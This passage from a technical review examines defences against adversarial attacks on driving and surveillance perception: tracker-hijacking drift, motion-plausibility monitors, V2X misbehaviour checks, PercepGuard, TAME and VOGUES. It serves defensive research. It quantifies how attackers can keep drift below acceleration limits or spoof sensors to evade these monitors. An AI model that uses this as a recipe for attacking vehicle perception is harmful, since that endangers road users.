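The nine-frame drift in the previous section, made in steps of 0.5 m, implies a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², which dry tyres can produce. Only a stricter limit, based on how people usually drive, would stop this attack.

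If the filter's velocity can change by no more than 3 m/s², the attacker has to reduce the steps to 0.3 m, and the track then needs 12 frames to cross the lane. The table gives the results for other limits and the quickest genuine lane change each would allow. A lane change here means moving 3.5 m sideways with an acceleration that follows one full sine wave.

| Sideways limit | Largest step per frame | Frames needed to cross 3.5 m | Quickest lane change allowed |
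|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 m/s² | 0.88 m | 6 | 1.6 s |
| 5 m/s² | 0.5 m | 9 | 2.1 s |
| 3 m/s² | 0.3 m | 12 | 2.7 s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.2 m | 15 | 3.3 s |
| 1 m/s² | 0.1 m | 23 | 4.7 s |

An acceleration limit of 3 m/s² delays the attack by only 0.3 seconds and already flags some evasive swerves. Lowering the limit to 1 m/s² delays the attack to 2.3 seconds but flags many ordinary lane changes. Adding a sideways speed limit of 2.6 m/s, the peak speed of the 2.7-second lane change, increases the number of frames the attacker needs only from 12 to 14. Once the track reaches that speed, the attacker can place the false detections exactly on the predicted positions, and the track keeps moving sideways at the same speed.

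The check also has to measure acceleration over several frames rather than apply the limit to the filter frame by frame. The filter changes its velocity estimate in fixed proportion to each innovation, so a per-frame limit of 3 m/s² is equivalent to a 0.3 m gate. Genuine innovations in the example have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so about 55% of them would break the limit.

### How noise hides acceleration

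The simplest measure of acceleration uses three consecutive positions:

$$a_k = \frac{x_{k+1} - 2x_k + x_{k-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, this estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ m at 10 frames per second, the estimate's standard deviation is 24.5 m/s², nearly three times the tyre limit. A car driving in a straight line would appear to exceed a 3 m/s² limit in about 90% of frames.

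The attack's first 0.5 m jump implies an acceleration of 50 m/s², or about two standard deviations of the noise. A threshold that flags 1% of genuine frames would be about 63 m/s², and the jump would exceed it only about 30% of the time. The next false detection gives −20 m/s², and the later ones a steady 5 m/s², well within the noise.

Position noise affects limits on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, even more. The standard deviation of jerk calculated from four positions is $\sqrt{20}\,\sigma/\Delta t^3$, or about 450 m/s³ here. A driver who reaches a braking acceleration of 8 m/s² in 0.2 seconds produces a jerk of only 40 m/s³. ETSI lists a check on sudden changes of acceleration, but it applies to messages in which vehicles report their own acceleration, so the receiver doesn't have to derive it from positions.

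Smoothing reduces the noise. If the check fits a parabola to the last $n$ positions, the standard deviation of the estimated acceleration falls to

$$\sigma_a = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta t^2}\sqrt{\frac{720}{n(n^2-1)(n^2-4)}}$$

The estimate also reacts more slowly. In the next table, the false detections start at the real car and accelerate away from it at a steady 5 m/s², covering 3.5 m in about 12 frames. The last column shows when the fitted acceleration passes 3 m/s² on average.

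| Positions in the fit | Noise in m/s², 0.1 m position error | Noise in m/s², 0.35 m position error | Frames until the estimate passes 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.5 | 87 | 2 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 19 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 8 |

With a position error of 0.1 m, a fit over nine positions wrongly flags just under 1% of frames for a car driving straight, and it detects the attack when the false detections have moved about 0.6 m. But the example filter assumes an error of about 0.35 m, which requires about 15 positions for the same false positive rate. The alarm then comes after eight frames, when the false detections have moved about 1.6 m. Both alarms come before the track has left the lane. An attacker who keeps the acceleration just under 3 m/s² mostly avoids the alarm but needs about 1.6 seconds to cross the lane, compared with 0.9 seconds for the original attack.

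### Appearing, vanishing and passing through walls

Other rules are that a car in open view can't appear from nowhere or vanish, and that two solid objects can't occupy the same ground at the same time. ETSI's examples include checks for a vehicle whose reported position lies inside a building or coincides with another sender's. For camera tracks, overlap checks also need positions on the ground, because bounding boxes in the image overlap whenever one car partly hides another.

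Engineers can write such rules into a runtime monitor, a component that checks stated safety properties while the system runs and triggers a corrective action when one fails. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a monitor should be simple enough to be highly reliable, and warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool generic monitors.

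A monitor by Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, accepts rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at different times. Their version can refer to an object's identity, class, confidence score and box. One of their two test rules concerns sudden appearance. With $P$ for the confidence score, it says in simplified notation:

$$\forall i:\ \big(P(i) > 0.8 \,\land\, i \text{ is away from the image edges}\big) \Rightarrow \text{in the previous frame, } i \text{ existed with } P(i) > 0.7$$

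The exception for the edges lets objects enter the camera's view normally. The rule makes no exception for hidden objects, so a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van breaks it. It also applies only to objects in the current frame, so it cannot flag a car that an attack has removed permanently. If a removed car reappears under the same identity number, the monitor detects the gap only when the car returns.

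The other rule requires each box to overlap the object's previous box by at least 30% of the new box's area. This would not stop most hijacking, because a box 100 pixels wide can move 70 pixels sideways in one frame and still pass. A real car with an equally wide box would fail if it crossed the image at 75 pixels per frame, because the rule compares the new box with the car's last position rather than its predicted one.

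Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the monitor in a driving simulator with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping into the street. They measured only computing time, so the experiments don't show how often the rules detect errors or raise false alarms. Both rules took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects, 14 to 23 with five, and 540 to 630 with ten. Even the slowest case took less than a millisecond, but the increase from five to ten objects was far more than the fourfold increase expected from comparing every pair.

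*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defence that looks for objects that vanish. It compares the detector's raw output, about 25,000 candidate boxes, with the output from half a second earlier. If the mean squared difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV traces which pixels contributed most to the change, masks them and runs the detector again.

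Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos, both in their original form and with moving digital patches added. For large patches, ADAV flagged 95% of attacked frames, and 83% of its alarms were correct. It also flagged about 19% of clean frames, assuming the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked frames, which fits the reported accuracy of 88%. For smaller patches, it flagged only 52% of attacked frames. Mu argues that false alarms matter less here because the masking step may find nothing suspicious and leave the image unchanged. This fits the detector's results on clean video, where accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. On attacked video, accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.36, so ADAV recovered more than half of what the attack had removed.

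But the comparison can fail after ADAV misses an attacked frame, because ADAV stores that frame's output as clean and uses it as the reference half a second later. If the same car is missing from both frames, they look consistent. A hijacking patch also probably changes the total much less than Mu's patches, which suppress most of the objects in the scene, because it hides one car and adds a false box nearby.

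Requiring the inconsistency to last for several frames would reduce false alarms. In *Weighted Average Precision*, Li and Velipasalar (2020) run the detector on each frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels. They raise an alarm only if the two results disagree for as long as the tracker's reserved age, the time it keeps a track without a matching detection, because they reason that the tracker can bridge shorter interruptions. That is true when an attack only erases detections, but a hijacking attack needs only two or three frames and would be over before the alarm.

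### Tests on messages between vehicles

Vehicle-to-vehicle messages offer a cleaner test of motion rules than camera tracks do. Each message carries a cryptographic signature and the sender's identity, so the receiver doesn't have to decide which measurement belongs to which vehicle. The signature proves who sent the message but not that the reported position is correct.

Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, published 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg to allow fair comparisons between checks. Each simulation lasts 100 seconds and contains between 35 and 519 vehicles, which send one message per second. Between 10% and 30% of the vehicles falsify their positions by reporting a fixed position, a random position, their true position plus either a constant offset or a random one of up to 300 m on each axis, or a position that eventually stops changing. Van der Heijden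 and colleagues tested four simple checks and counted every received message as one decision.

| Check | Condition for an alarm | Best results | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance range | The reported position is beyond radio range | Fixed and random positions | Misses false positions within range; a short range setting flags honest senders |
| Speed | The reported speed doesn't match the distance covered since the last message | Random positions and random offsets | Flags honest cars that brake; misses a constant offset |
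| Distance moved | The sender has hardly moved | Fixed positions and eventual stops | Misses random positions and all offsets |
| Sudden appearance | An unknown sender is already close | Never better than the other checks | Extremely low precision, meaning that most alarms are false |

The speed check raises false alarms because a car's speed can change within a second. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² ends each second 2.5 m/s slower than its average speed during that second, and that difference already equals the strictest threshold in the test. Comparing the distance with the average of the last two reported speeds would remove most of this error. The sudden appearance check probably fails because buildings and lost messages can hide a car until it is close, just as a van can hide a pedestrian from a camera.

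In a constant offset attack, the attacker reports a position about 290 m from its real one, but every change of position is genuine, so speed, acceleration and turning are all correct. When 30% of the vehicles were attackers, about 30% of the alarms from the distance check were correct at every threshold, no better than flagging messages at random. The speed check did about as badly. Any rule that uses only changes in position has the same weakness. The error can be revealed only by an outside reference, such as radio range, a road map or another sensor.

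None of the attackers in the 2018 data adapted to the checks, and most made errors of tens or hundreds of metres. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added realistic sensor errors and more attacks. *VeReMi NextGen* includes subtler attacks, such as feigned braking and reversed headings, which its developers found harder to detect than those in the 2020 version. The original family of attacks is still used as a benchmark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests several of them, along with messages that contain correct values but arrive late. At 108 km/h, a one-second delay makes a car appear 30 m behind its real position, but its movement still looks plausible.

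The receiver can obtain an outside reference from the radio signal itself. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a check that estimates the sender's distance $\hat d$ from the received signal and compares it with the distance $d_{\text{decl}}$ implied by the reported position. It drops a report if the reported position is out of radio range, or if

$$|d_{\text{decl}} - \hat d| > \tau\,\hat d$$

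where $\tau$ is the tolerance. The check works only for messages received directly, because a forwarded message carries no signal from the original sender. It also can't notice a false position at the correct distance but in the wrong direction. During tuning, the researchers tried lowering the trust score of any sender whose report failed, but they abandoned the idea because signal noise caused honest vehicles to lose trust.

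## Does the object move like the class it is given?

ETSI's speed limits are too loose to catch most cars that a detector mislabels as "person". A class–trajectory consistency check can be much stricter because it compares the track with how people, cars or bicycles usually appear and move in traffic. An early example is PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2023. It detects nearly all attacks that change only the label. Attackers who also change the box's shape or position evade it more often, and the evidence that speed data solve this problem is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

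### How PercepGuard compares a track with its label

A misclassification attack can leave the track almost unchanged, so PercepGuard also estimates the class from the track alone and compares that estimate with the detector's label.

In the basic version, each frame supplies four numbers per object: the two coordinates of the box's centre, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, combines the new box $b_i$ with its memory $g_{i-1}$ of the earlier ones:

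$$g_i = R_\theta(b_i,\, g_{i-1}), \qquad c'_i = \arg\max_c\, C(g_i)_c$$

$R_\theta$ is a long short-term memory layer with 50 units, a standard design that learns which earlier information to keep. $C$ turns the memory into a probability for each class, and $c'$ is the most probable class. Once the track reaches a minimum length, PercepGuard raises an alarm whenever $c'$ differs from the detector's class. The check uses no pixels, so it works the same way whether a sticker, a screen or a projector caused the wrong label.

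The shape and movement of a box are clues to the object's class. A person's box is usually taller than it is wide, and a car's is usually wider than it is tall. A car driving ahead tends to stay near the centre of the image, while a pedestrian on the pavement starts near the centre when far away and drifts towards the edge as the camera vehicle approaches. In American video, pedestrians drift mostly to the right, because the nearer pavement is on that side. Man and colleagues therefore advise against training the network on American video and using it in Britain, though they think some extra training might be enough to adapt it.

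### A car labelled "person" at 40 mph

Suppose the ego vehicle follows a car at 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s, and a patch makes the detector label that car "person". The height $h$ of a box is inversely proportional to the object's distance $Z$, so the object's speed along the road is

$$u = v_e - Z\,\frac{\dot h}{h}$$

where $v_e$ is the ego vehicle's speed and $\dot h/h$ is the relative growth of the box per second. If the box keeps its size, the last term is zero and the "person" is moving at 17.9 m/s, faster than any sprinter. A real pedestrian 20 m ahead, walking away at 1.5 m/s, would be only 11.8 m away after half a second, and the box would be 1.7 times as tall.

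PercepGuard does not contain this formula, so its network has to learn the relation from examples. The basic version also lacks $v_e$. Without it, a car driving ahead at 40 mph produces the same steady box as an object standing in front of a stopped vehicle, so only the shape and position of the box distinguish the car from a person waiting to cross.

An adaptive attacker can exploit this by changing the box's shape without moving it. In one example from Man and colleagues, a patch changed a car's label to "person" and narrowed the box until it was taller than wide, and PercepGuard accepted the result as a person.

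The extended version also gives the network the ego vehicle's velocity and the object's velocity relative to it, each with three components, which brings the input to ten numbers per frame. The network can then learn that no pedestrian keeps pace with a vehicle traveling at 40 mph, whatever the shape of the box.

### Tests on recorded and simulated video

Man and colleagues tested the basic version on BDD100K, a large set of recorded driving videos, using about 5,000 objects in five classes (bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks). They tested the extended version on 1,000 videos from the driving simulator Carla, with three classes (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs).

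On unattacked tracks, the network chose the wrong class in 5% of cases on BDD100K and 8% in Carla, which Man and colleagues report as the false positive rates. They attribute the higher rate in Carla to the detector, YOLOv3, which was trained on real photographs. Adding the velocities did not noticeably change the Carla rate.

These rates may be optimistic. Man and colleagues linked the boxes over time by matching the detector's boxes to the dataset's labelled boxes, so the tracks probably contain fewer identity switches than an actual tracker would produce. The 5% also appears to count one decision per track, but the algorithm repeats the comparison at every new frame and can raise a false alarm each time.

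All the simulated attacks tried to turn a car into a person. The adaptive attacker minimised

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert + \mu_{MC}L_{MC} + \mu_{ST}L_{ST}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the video. $L_{MC}$ is positive as long as the detector scores another class above "person", and $L_{ST}$ is the same quantity for PercepGuard's network. Man and colleagues set both weights to 100, so fooling the two networks mattered far more than keeping the change small. The unaware attack used the same formula without the last term.

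The next table reports rates per object, and its detection rates include only objects misclassified under attack. An attack succeeds if it changes an object's label without being detected, so the success rate is the misclassification rate times one minus the detection rate. Patch sizes are for a 416×416-pixel image.

| Attack | Data | Misclassified | Detection rate | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
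| Unaware, 20×20 patch | BDD100K, boxes only | 83.47% | 99.63% | 0.3% |
| Unaware, 60×60 patch | BDD100K, boxes only | 92.94% | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptive, 20×20 patch | BDD100K, boxes only | 73.25% | 98.74% | 0.9% |
| Adaptive, 40×40 patch | BDD100K, boxes only | 80.49% | 90.33% | 7.8% |
| Adaptive, 60×60 patch | BDD100K, boxes only | 87.6% | 85.67% | 12.6% |
| Adaptive, most of the scene | BDD100K, boxes only | 88.08% | 42.35% | 50.8% (printed as 62.7%) |
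| Adaptive, 60×60 patch | Carla, with velocities | 88.76% | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Adaptive, most of the scene | Carla, with velocities | 90.67% | 96.91% | 2.8% (printed as 1.9%) |

It's unclear how much movement contributes to the near-total detection of unaware attacks, because Man and colleagues did not test a version that ignores shape. A car with a false label usually still has a car-shaped box, so even a simple rule that people are taller than they are wide would probably detect many of these attacks.

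Against adaptive attackers, the detection rate falls as the patch grows. A 60×60 patch covers only 2% of the image but is enough to hide the rear of most cars in the dataset. In a separate test, Man and colleagues changed the boxes directly, without a patch. For more than 87% of 181 sequences, they could change the network's output only by reducing the overlap between the old and new boxes to 50% or less. That is a large change, but narrowing a car's box from 100 to 40 pixels without changing its height would achieve it.

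The attack on most of the scene simulates a projector that can alter everything except the sky. The area it can alter makes up more than half of the image, which gives the attacker far more freedom to move the boxes. PercepGuard detected only 42.35% of the misclassified objects on BDD100K. The paper reports an attack success rate of 62.7%, but its formula gives $0.8808 \times (1 - 0.4235)$, or about 51%, so at least one of the three printed figures must be wrong. If the detection rate is wrong, it should be about 29%.

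### How much do the velocities add?

Man and colleagues credit the velocities with raising the detection rate against 60×60 patches from 85.67% to 99.35%. But the first figure comes from real video with five classes and the second from simulated video with three, and separating vehicles from pedestrians and traffic signs may be easier. An adaptive attack in Carla on a network that receives only boxes would settle this. Man and colleagues trained such a network and measured its false positive rate, but they do not report attacks on it. The differences in video and classes also confound the improvement from 42.35% to 96.91% for attacks on most of the scene.

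The abstract also combines results from the two datasets. The 5% false positive rate is from BDD100K, while the 99% detection rate against adaptive attacks is from Carla, where the false positive rate was 8%.

Better evidence comes from a test in which the attacker could also falsify the velocities, because all of its results come from Carla and use 60×60 patches:

| Sensors the attacker controls | Detection rate | Attack succeeds |
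|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% | 13.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 72.74% | 24.8% |

LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, supplies the relative velocity here. Falsifying that velocity helps the attacker little, probably because the network can also infer relative velocity from changes in the size of the box. Falsifying the ego vehicle's speed helps much more, which shows that the network relies on this speed, as expected from the 40 mph example. We can't infer from this result how well a network without velocities would have done, because a network that has learned to rely on speed is especially easy to mislead with a false one.

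With the same patch size, an attacker who controls all three sensors evades PercepGuard more often than one who faces the basic version. Each extra input is useful only while the attacker can't change it. Man and colleagues argue that attacking all three sensors would be extremely difficult, because the attacker would have to synchronise the attacks and place equipment within a few centimetres of the speed sensor.

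PercepGuard may also need more time than Man and colleagues report. On unattacked tracks, its accuracy stops improving after four or five frames. They describe five frames as 0.17 seconds, which assumes 30 frames per second. But both datasets contain only five frames per second, so the tested tracks took about a second to reach five frames. At 40 mph, the vehicle travels 18 m in a second and 3 m in 0.17 seconds.

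Running the same network on 30 frames per second would not necessarily make it faster. Objects would move only a sixth as far between frames, so they would appear much slower than those in the training data. A designer could train a new network at the higher frame rate, but small movements are harder to distinguish from detector noise.

### Tests on the road

For the road tests, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and filmed it from a following vehicle. In other runs, a projector on the following vehicle's dashboard cast the images onto the truck. They recorded 45 videos in a car park and on a campus street. They used the network from Carla, with speeds from the dashcam's GPS. An attack counted as successful if the detector gave the wrong class in three consecutive frames.

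PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. The paper gives 45 as the number of both videos and attacks, but the attacks fooled the detector in only 20–63% of attempts, so the total number of attempts is unclear.

Both misses occurred when the monitor showed an ordinary picture of a person and the two vehicles were moving at 2 mph. A pedestrian could easily walk at that speed, so the track did not conflict with the label. PercepGuard detected 83.3% of attacks of this type, which with two misses implies only 12 attacks in total.

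Man and colleagues argue that a human driver could handle such failures because they happen at low speed. A driverless vehicle has no such backup, and in slow traffic a car labelled "person" could cause repeated needless stops.

The patches that Man and colleagues optimised to get the truck classified as a "person" never evaded PercepGuard on the road, even when they were adaptive. However, the monitor displaying them could only show the equivalent of a 20×20 patch at 5 m, and PercepGuard had already detected 98.74% of adaptive attacks of that size on recorded video. A 60×60 patch would need a 120-inch screen, which Man and colleagues estimate would cost about $40,000.

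The road tests also probably included few adaptive attacks. These attacks fooled the detector in 45.5% of attempts with the monitor and 20% with the projector, which would fit 5 of 11 and 1 of 5 attempts. The street had a speed limit of 25 mph or less, so the tests did not include a car at 40 mph. Man and colleagues report no false positive rate for the drives.

PercepGuard is of little use if the label is correct. It flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in which an attack shifted the boxes slightly without changing the class, according to *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), although Man and colleagues had suggested that it might also detect tracker hijacking. Its good results against adaptive patches also don't extend to every attacker. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a later attack on a person-following drone that reduced PercepGuard's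 detection rate to 2.8%.

### Comparisons with other defences

Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with two defences that examine single frames. NIC checks for unusual activity inside an image classifier, and SCEME checks whether an object fits the other objects and the background in the frame. Man and colleagues combined the frame results into one decision per track, using either the share of suspicious frames or the longest run of them.

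PercepGuard did better than NIC in every test, but NIC was at a disadvantage. NIC protects classifiers that process one image of one object, so Man and colleagues had to cut each object out of the frame. The patches they used had also been optimised against a detector instead of the classifier. NIC could not detect ordinary pictures of people, because these do not produce the unusual activity it relies on.

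The comparison with SCEME is fairer because both defences used the same detector, Faster R-CNN. PercepGuard detected 98% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 5%. When Man and colleagues replaced its yes-or-no comparison with an adjustable threshold on the network's confidence, it gave a better trade-off between detection and false positives than SCEME. SCEME's results also varied with the number of objects in the scene, while PercepGuard's hardly changed. A single frame can't show whether a "person" in the middle of the road is crossing in front of a stopped vehicle or is really a car keeping pace with a moving one.

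The two approaches can also work together. Man and colleagues fed SCEME's description of each object's surroundings into a recurrent network over five frames. The combination detected 98% of 200 attacked sequences with a false positive rate of 3%, but they report no adaptive attacks on it.

PercepGuard did less well in a test by other researchers. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that inserts small images near suspicious parts of a frame. An attacker's patch easily disrupts one type of image, so the detector's failure to find it indicates an attack. The other type is meant to make the detector recognise the attacked object again.

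To compare their defence with PercepGuard, Feng and colleagues built 147 sequences from BDD100K in which YOLOv3 labelled cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781, and the three versions of their defence scored 0.812 to 0.834. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. The differences are small for a test of this size, and Feng and colleagues call the results comparable.

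The score is hard to compare with PercepGuard's original results because Feng and colleagues do not say how many unattacked sequences they used. If they also used 147 of these and the false positive rate was 5%, a score of 0.781 corresponds to a detection rate of about 67%. At the same false positive rate, a detection rate of 99% would produce that score only if the test had about 11 unattacked sequences for every attacked one.

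### Correcting the label

PercepGuard warns the planning software that something is wrong but does not correct the label. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception*, use the disagreement between an object's appearance and its movement both to detect the problem and to correct the label.

Their network takes the detector's internal image features and, separately, nine numbers that describe the object's position on the ground, size, velocity and acceleration. It splits the movement into slow trends and rapid jitter. PercepGuard compares its two estimates only at the end, but here the movement also influences how the network interprets the image features. The network then produces two sets of class probabilities, $P_{\text{vis}}$ from appearance and $P_{\text{kin}}$ from movement, and measures their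 disagreement:

$$E = \sum_y \big(P_{\text{kin}}(y) - P_{\text{vis}}(y)\big)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{kin}}(y)}{P_{\text{vis}}(y)}$$

Liu and colleagues call this the TAME (trajectory–appearance mutual exclusion) energy. If $E$ is at most 0.2, the system keeps the label based on appearance. Otherwise, it uses the label based on movement.

Suppose the movement suggests a car with 90% probability and a person with 10%, while the appearance suggests the reverse. Then $E$ is 3.5, and the system changes "person" to "car". If the appearance suggests a car with 80% probability, $E$ is only 0.08. At 70%, $E$ is 0.27, which exceeds the threshold even though both estimates favour "car". The system would treat this as an inconsistency but keep the label.

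The table gives results for nuScenes, another recorded driving dataset. The attacks use RP2, a method for making printable patches. The corrected share refers to objects that the attack had misclassified. PhySense is an earlier defence that also considers texture and interactions between objects.

| Defence | Attack | Detection rate | Labels corrected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
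| PercepGuard | Unaware | 86.3% | 73.1% | 23.6% |
| PhySense | Unaware | 91.5% | 86.5% | 8.8% |
| TAME | Unaware | 93.5% | 92.1% | 4.1% |
| TAME | Adaptive, smoother movement | 80.5% | 78.6% | 11.8% |
| TAME | Adaptive, lower TAME energy | 76.1% | 72.4% | 12.5% |
| TAME | Adaptive, less jitter | 78.4% | 72.5% | 12.1% |

The comparison favours TAME because Liu and colleagues trained it on examples of RP2 attacks, while the original PercepGuard learned only from unattacked tracks. But TAME also corrected 91.0% and 87.6% of labels under two types of attack that it had not seen in training, so this advantage does not fully explain its results. PercepGuard's false positive rate of 23.6% is nearly five times its original 5%, and the change of dataset could account for part of the increase. When Man and colleagues trained their network in Carla and tested it on BDD100K, its false positive rate was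 17%.

Liu and colleagues tested adaptive attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and the defence. The most effective one optimised the patch to both change the label and reduce $E$, which lowered the share of corrected labels from 92.1% to 72.4%. But the attacker had no control over the tracker, and one who could also move the track might do better. All the attacks were simulated, with software drawing the patches onto recorded video.

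Some of the figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. The false positive rate counts only unattacked objects, so an adaptive attack should not change it if the threshold stays the same, but the reported rate triples. The paper defines the false negative rate as the share of attacked objects that still have the wrong label after correction. With 72.4% corrected, that rate should be 27.6%, but the paper gives 16.9%.

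The defence also performs worse when moved to another detector without retraining. For medium-sized RP2 patches on BDD100K, the share of corrected labels fell from 92.8% with YOLOv8 to 78.9% with Faster R-CNN, and the false positive rate rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. The defence adds a modest 15 to 19 milliseconds of computing time per frame.

Automatic correction makes false alarms more serious. If someone on a skateboard moves like a cyclist, PercepGuard raises a false alarm but keeps the label "person". TAME could replace the correct label with a wrong one, and the planning software might then predict the wrong behaviour. Man and colleagues recommend reporting an anomaly to the planning software instead of telling it to ignore the object.

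### Measuring the movement with radar

PercepGuard's boxes and TAME's movement data both come from the camera, so a patch that changes the label can also distort the track used to check it. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) avoids this by taking the class from a camera on the shore and the movement from radar. The aim is to recognise an uncrewed attack boat disguised as, for example, a pleasure craft. Even if the camera image leads to the wrong class, the boat still has to move like a pleasure craft to pass the check.

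No public radar tracks of such attacks exist, so the check uses only normal traffic to set two limits for each class, one on speed and one on the closing rate, which is how fast the boat approaches the protected site. For recreational boats, the limits are 21.9 and 10.9 knots.

Reifschneider tested the check on recorded tracks of harmless vessels, replacing the last part of each with a simulated attack. The tracks came from the vessels' own position broadcasts, used in place of radar. When boats labelled as recreational headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, starting within 4 nautical miles, the closing-rate limit flagged 94–95% of them. The speed limit flagged only about 12%, because many pleasure craft travel that fast. The attackers differed by heading directly for the site at that speed.

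These simple limits worked better than statistical models fitted to many features of the tracks. The best of those models flagged 80–81%. Together, the limits raised false alarms for 4.9% of all harmless approaches and 12.3% of those by recreational boats. A boat that stays below both limits raises no alarm, but it needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from 6 nautical miles away.

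## What reveals a plausible track that has left its object?

If an attacker shifts the track of a car ahead into the next lane, the result looks like a normal lane change, and the label "car" is still correct. A check that compares movement with class therefore finds no inconsistency. Muller and colleagues tested this on PercepGuard, SCEME and KEMLP, a defence that applies hand-written rules about each class. They moved vehicle tracks in BDD100K videos 200 pixels to the left or right, and in a separate test they removed all tracks. None of the three defences detected any of the attacks.

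A detection rate of exactly 0% is a little surprising for hijacking, because PercepGuard raises false alarms on about 5% of unattacked BDD100K tracks and should have flagged a few hijacked ones by chance. Muller and colleagues don't say how many attacks they tried. For removed tracks, the result follows from PercepGuard's design. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *VisionGuard* that a check on an object's motion can't detect a hidden object because there is nothing left to measure.

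A defence against hijacking needs evidence of the object's position that doesn't come from the track. VOGUES gets it from the visible parts of people and vehicles. Two other defences from 2024, PhySense and PhyScout, also add evidence from the camera image, but they were not designed to counter hijacking.

### Matching parts with boxes

VOGUES runs a separate set of networks on the camera image. One crops the image tightly around each person or vehicle, and another, called a pose estimator, marks key points in each crop. These are the head, torso and limbs for a person, and up to 20 points such as the wheels and bumper for a vehicle. VOGUES then removes duplicates, leaving one set of key points per object.

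For each class, it then compares the number of part sets with the number of tracked boxes and raises an alarm if they differ. Otherwise, it draws the smallest box around each part set and allows a match with a tracked box only if the two boxes overlap by at least 0.5 on the same scale that SORT uses.

A standard matching algorithm searches for a one-to-one pairing of all boxes and part sets, and VOGUES raises an alarm if no such pairing exists. If one exists, a recurrent network predicts the current parts from those in earlier frames. VOGUES also raises an alarm if the predicted and actual parts differ greatly.

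Suppose a security camera tracks a pedestrian with a box 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, and the parts fill a 52-by-170-pixel area in the middle of it. The overlap is 0.82, so the box and the parts match. An attacker then shifts the track 200 pixels to the left, away from the restricted door the person is approaching. The parts stay with the person, the overlap falls to zero and VOGUES raises an alarm.

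The attacker could project a realistic picture of a person into the empty box so that the box contains parts. But the real person's parts would still be visible, so there would be two sets of parts and only one box.

To get past the matching, the attacker must also make the pose estimator place the real person's parts in the false box. This tends to produce stretched limbs and impossible postures, because points such as the head and neck are harder to move than others. In this example, the parts would also jump 200 pixels between frames. The recurrent network is meant to detect such errors.

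Unlike a gate, the overlap limit does not move with the track. In the example, the track can drift at most about 17 pixels from the person, however slowly the attacker shifts it. If the parts fit the box exactly, the limit is a third of the box's width, or 0.6 m for a car 1.8 m wide. In the slow drift attack, where each false detection lies 0.25 m from the current prediction, the track is 0.65 m off after four frames, which exceeds the limit. The cumulative innovation test took 36 frames to detect the same attack.

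The overlap rule is less strict about boxes that grow. Muller and colleagues chose it over simply checking whether the parts lie inside the box, because that check would miss an attack that stretches a parked car's box into the road. But with a threshold of 0.5, the box can still double in width, so the parked car could appear to extend 1.8 m into the road.

VOGUES can also detect misclassification, because a car labelled "person" has no human parts. Muller and colleagues exclude object creation, because a realistic phantom object has parts too. Identity transfer should also go unnoticed, because it changes only the identity numbers and leaves a correct box around each person.

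### How often VOGUES detected attacks

The digital tests used 19,562 still images of people and 197 driving videos. VOGUES detected 99.49% of attacks on pedestrians and 100% of those on vehicles. For each image or video, it detected either all the attacks or none, so the rates were identical for hijacking, track suppression, misclassification and object removal. The four results are therefore one test of how reliably the pose estimator finds parts that the attack has not disturbed. The tests on still images also couldn't check whether the parts move plausibly.

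For the physical tests, Muller and colleagues used a projector to hijack tracks. To change the labels of vehicles, they mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of one. They counted only attacks that fooled the detector or tracker. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of videos:

| Attack | Vehicles detected | Pedestrians detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 30 of 33 | 16 of 16 | 93.9% |
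| Misclassification | 33 of 36 | 16 of 16 | 94.2% |
| Both | 63 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 94.1% |

Some of the missed attacks were on distant vehicles in the dark. The 96.78% in the paper's abstract is the simple average of 99.49% and 94.06%, although the digital tests had almost 200 times as many cases.

The hijacking tests used a Siamese tracker. The matching step should also work with a tracker based on a Kalman filter, but ordinary occlusions could cause false alarms. When a lorry hides a car, such a tracker may keep the car's track for up to two seconds. During that time, the track has a box but no visible parts, which VOGUES treats as an attack.

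On 3,042 unattacked samples, the reported false positive rate was 1.78% for driving, 2.98% for surveillance and 3.29% overall. The overall rate can't be higher than both of the two separate rates, and weighting them by number of samples gives about 2.3%. Each sample counted once, however many alarms it produced, so the rates don't show how often a driver would get a false alarm.

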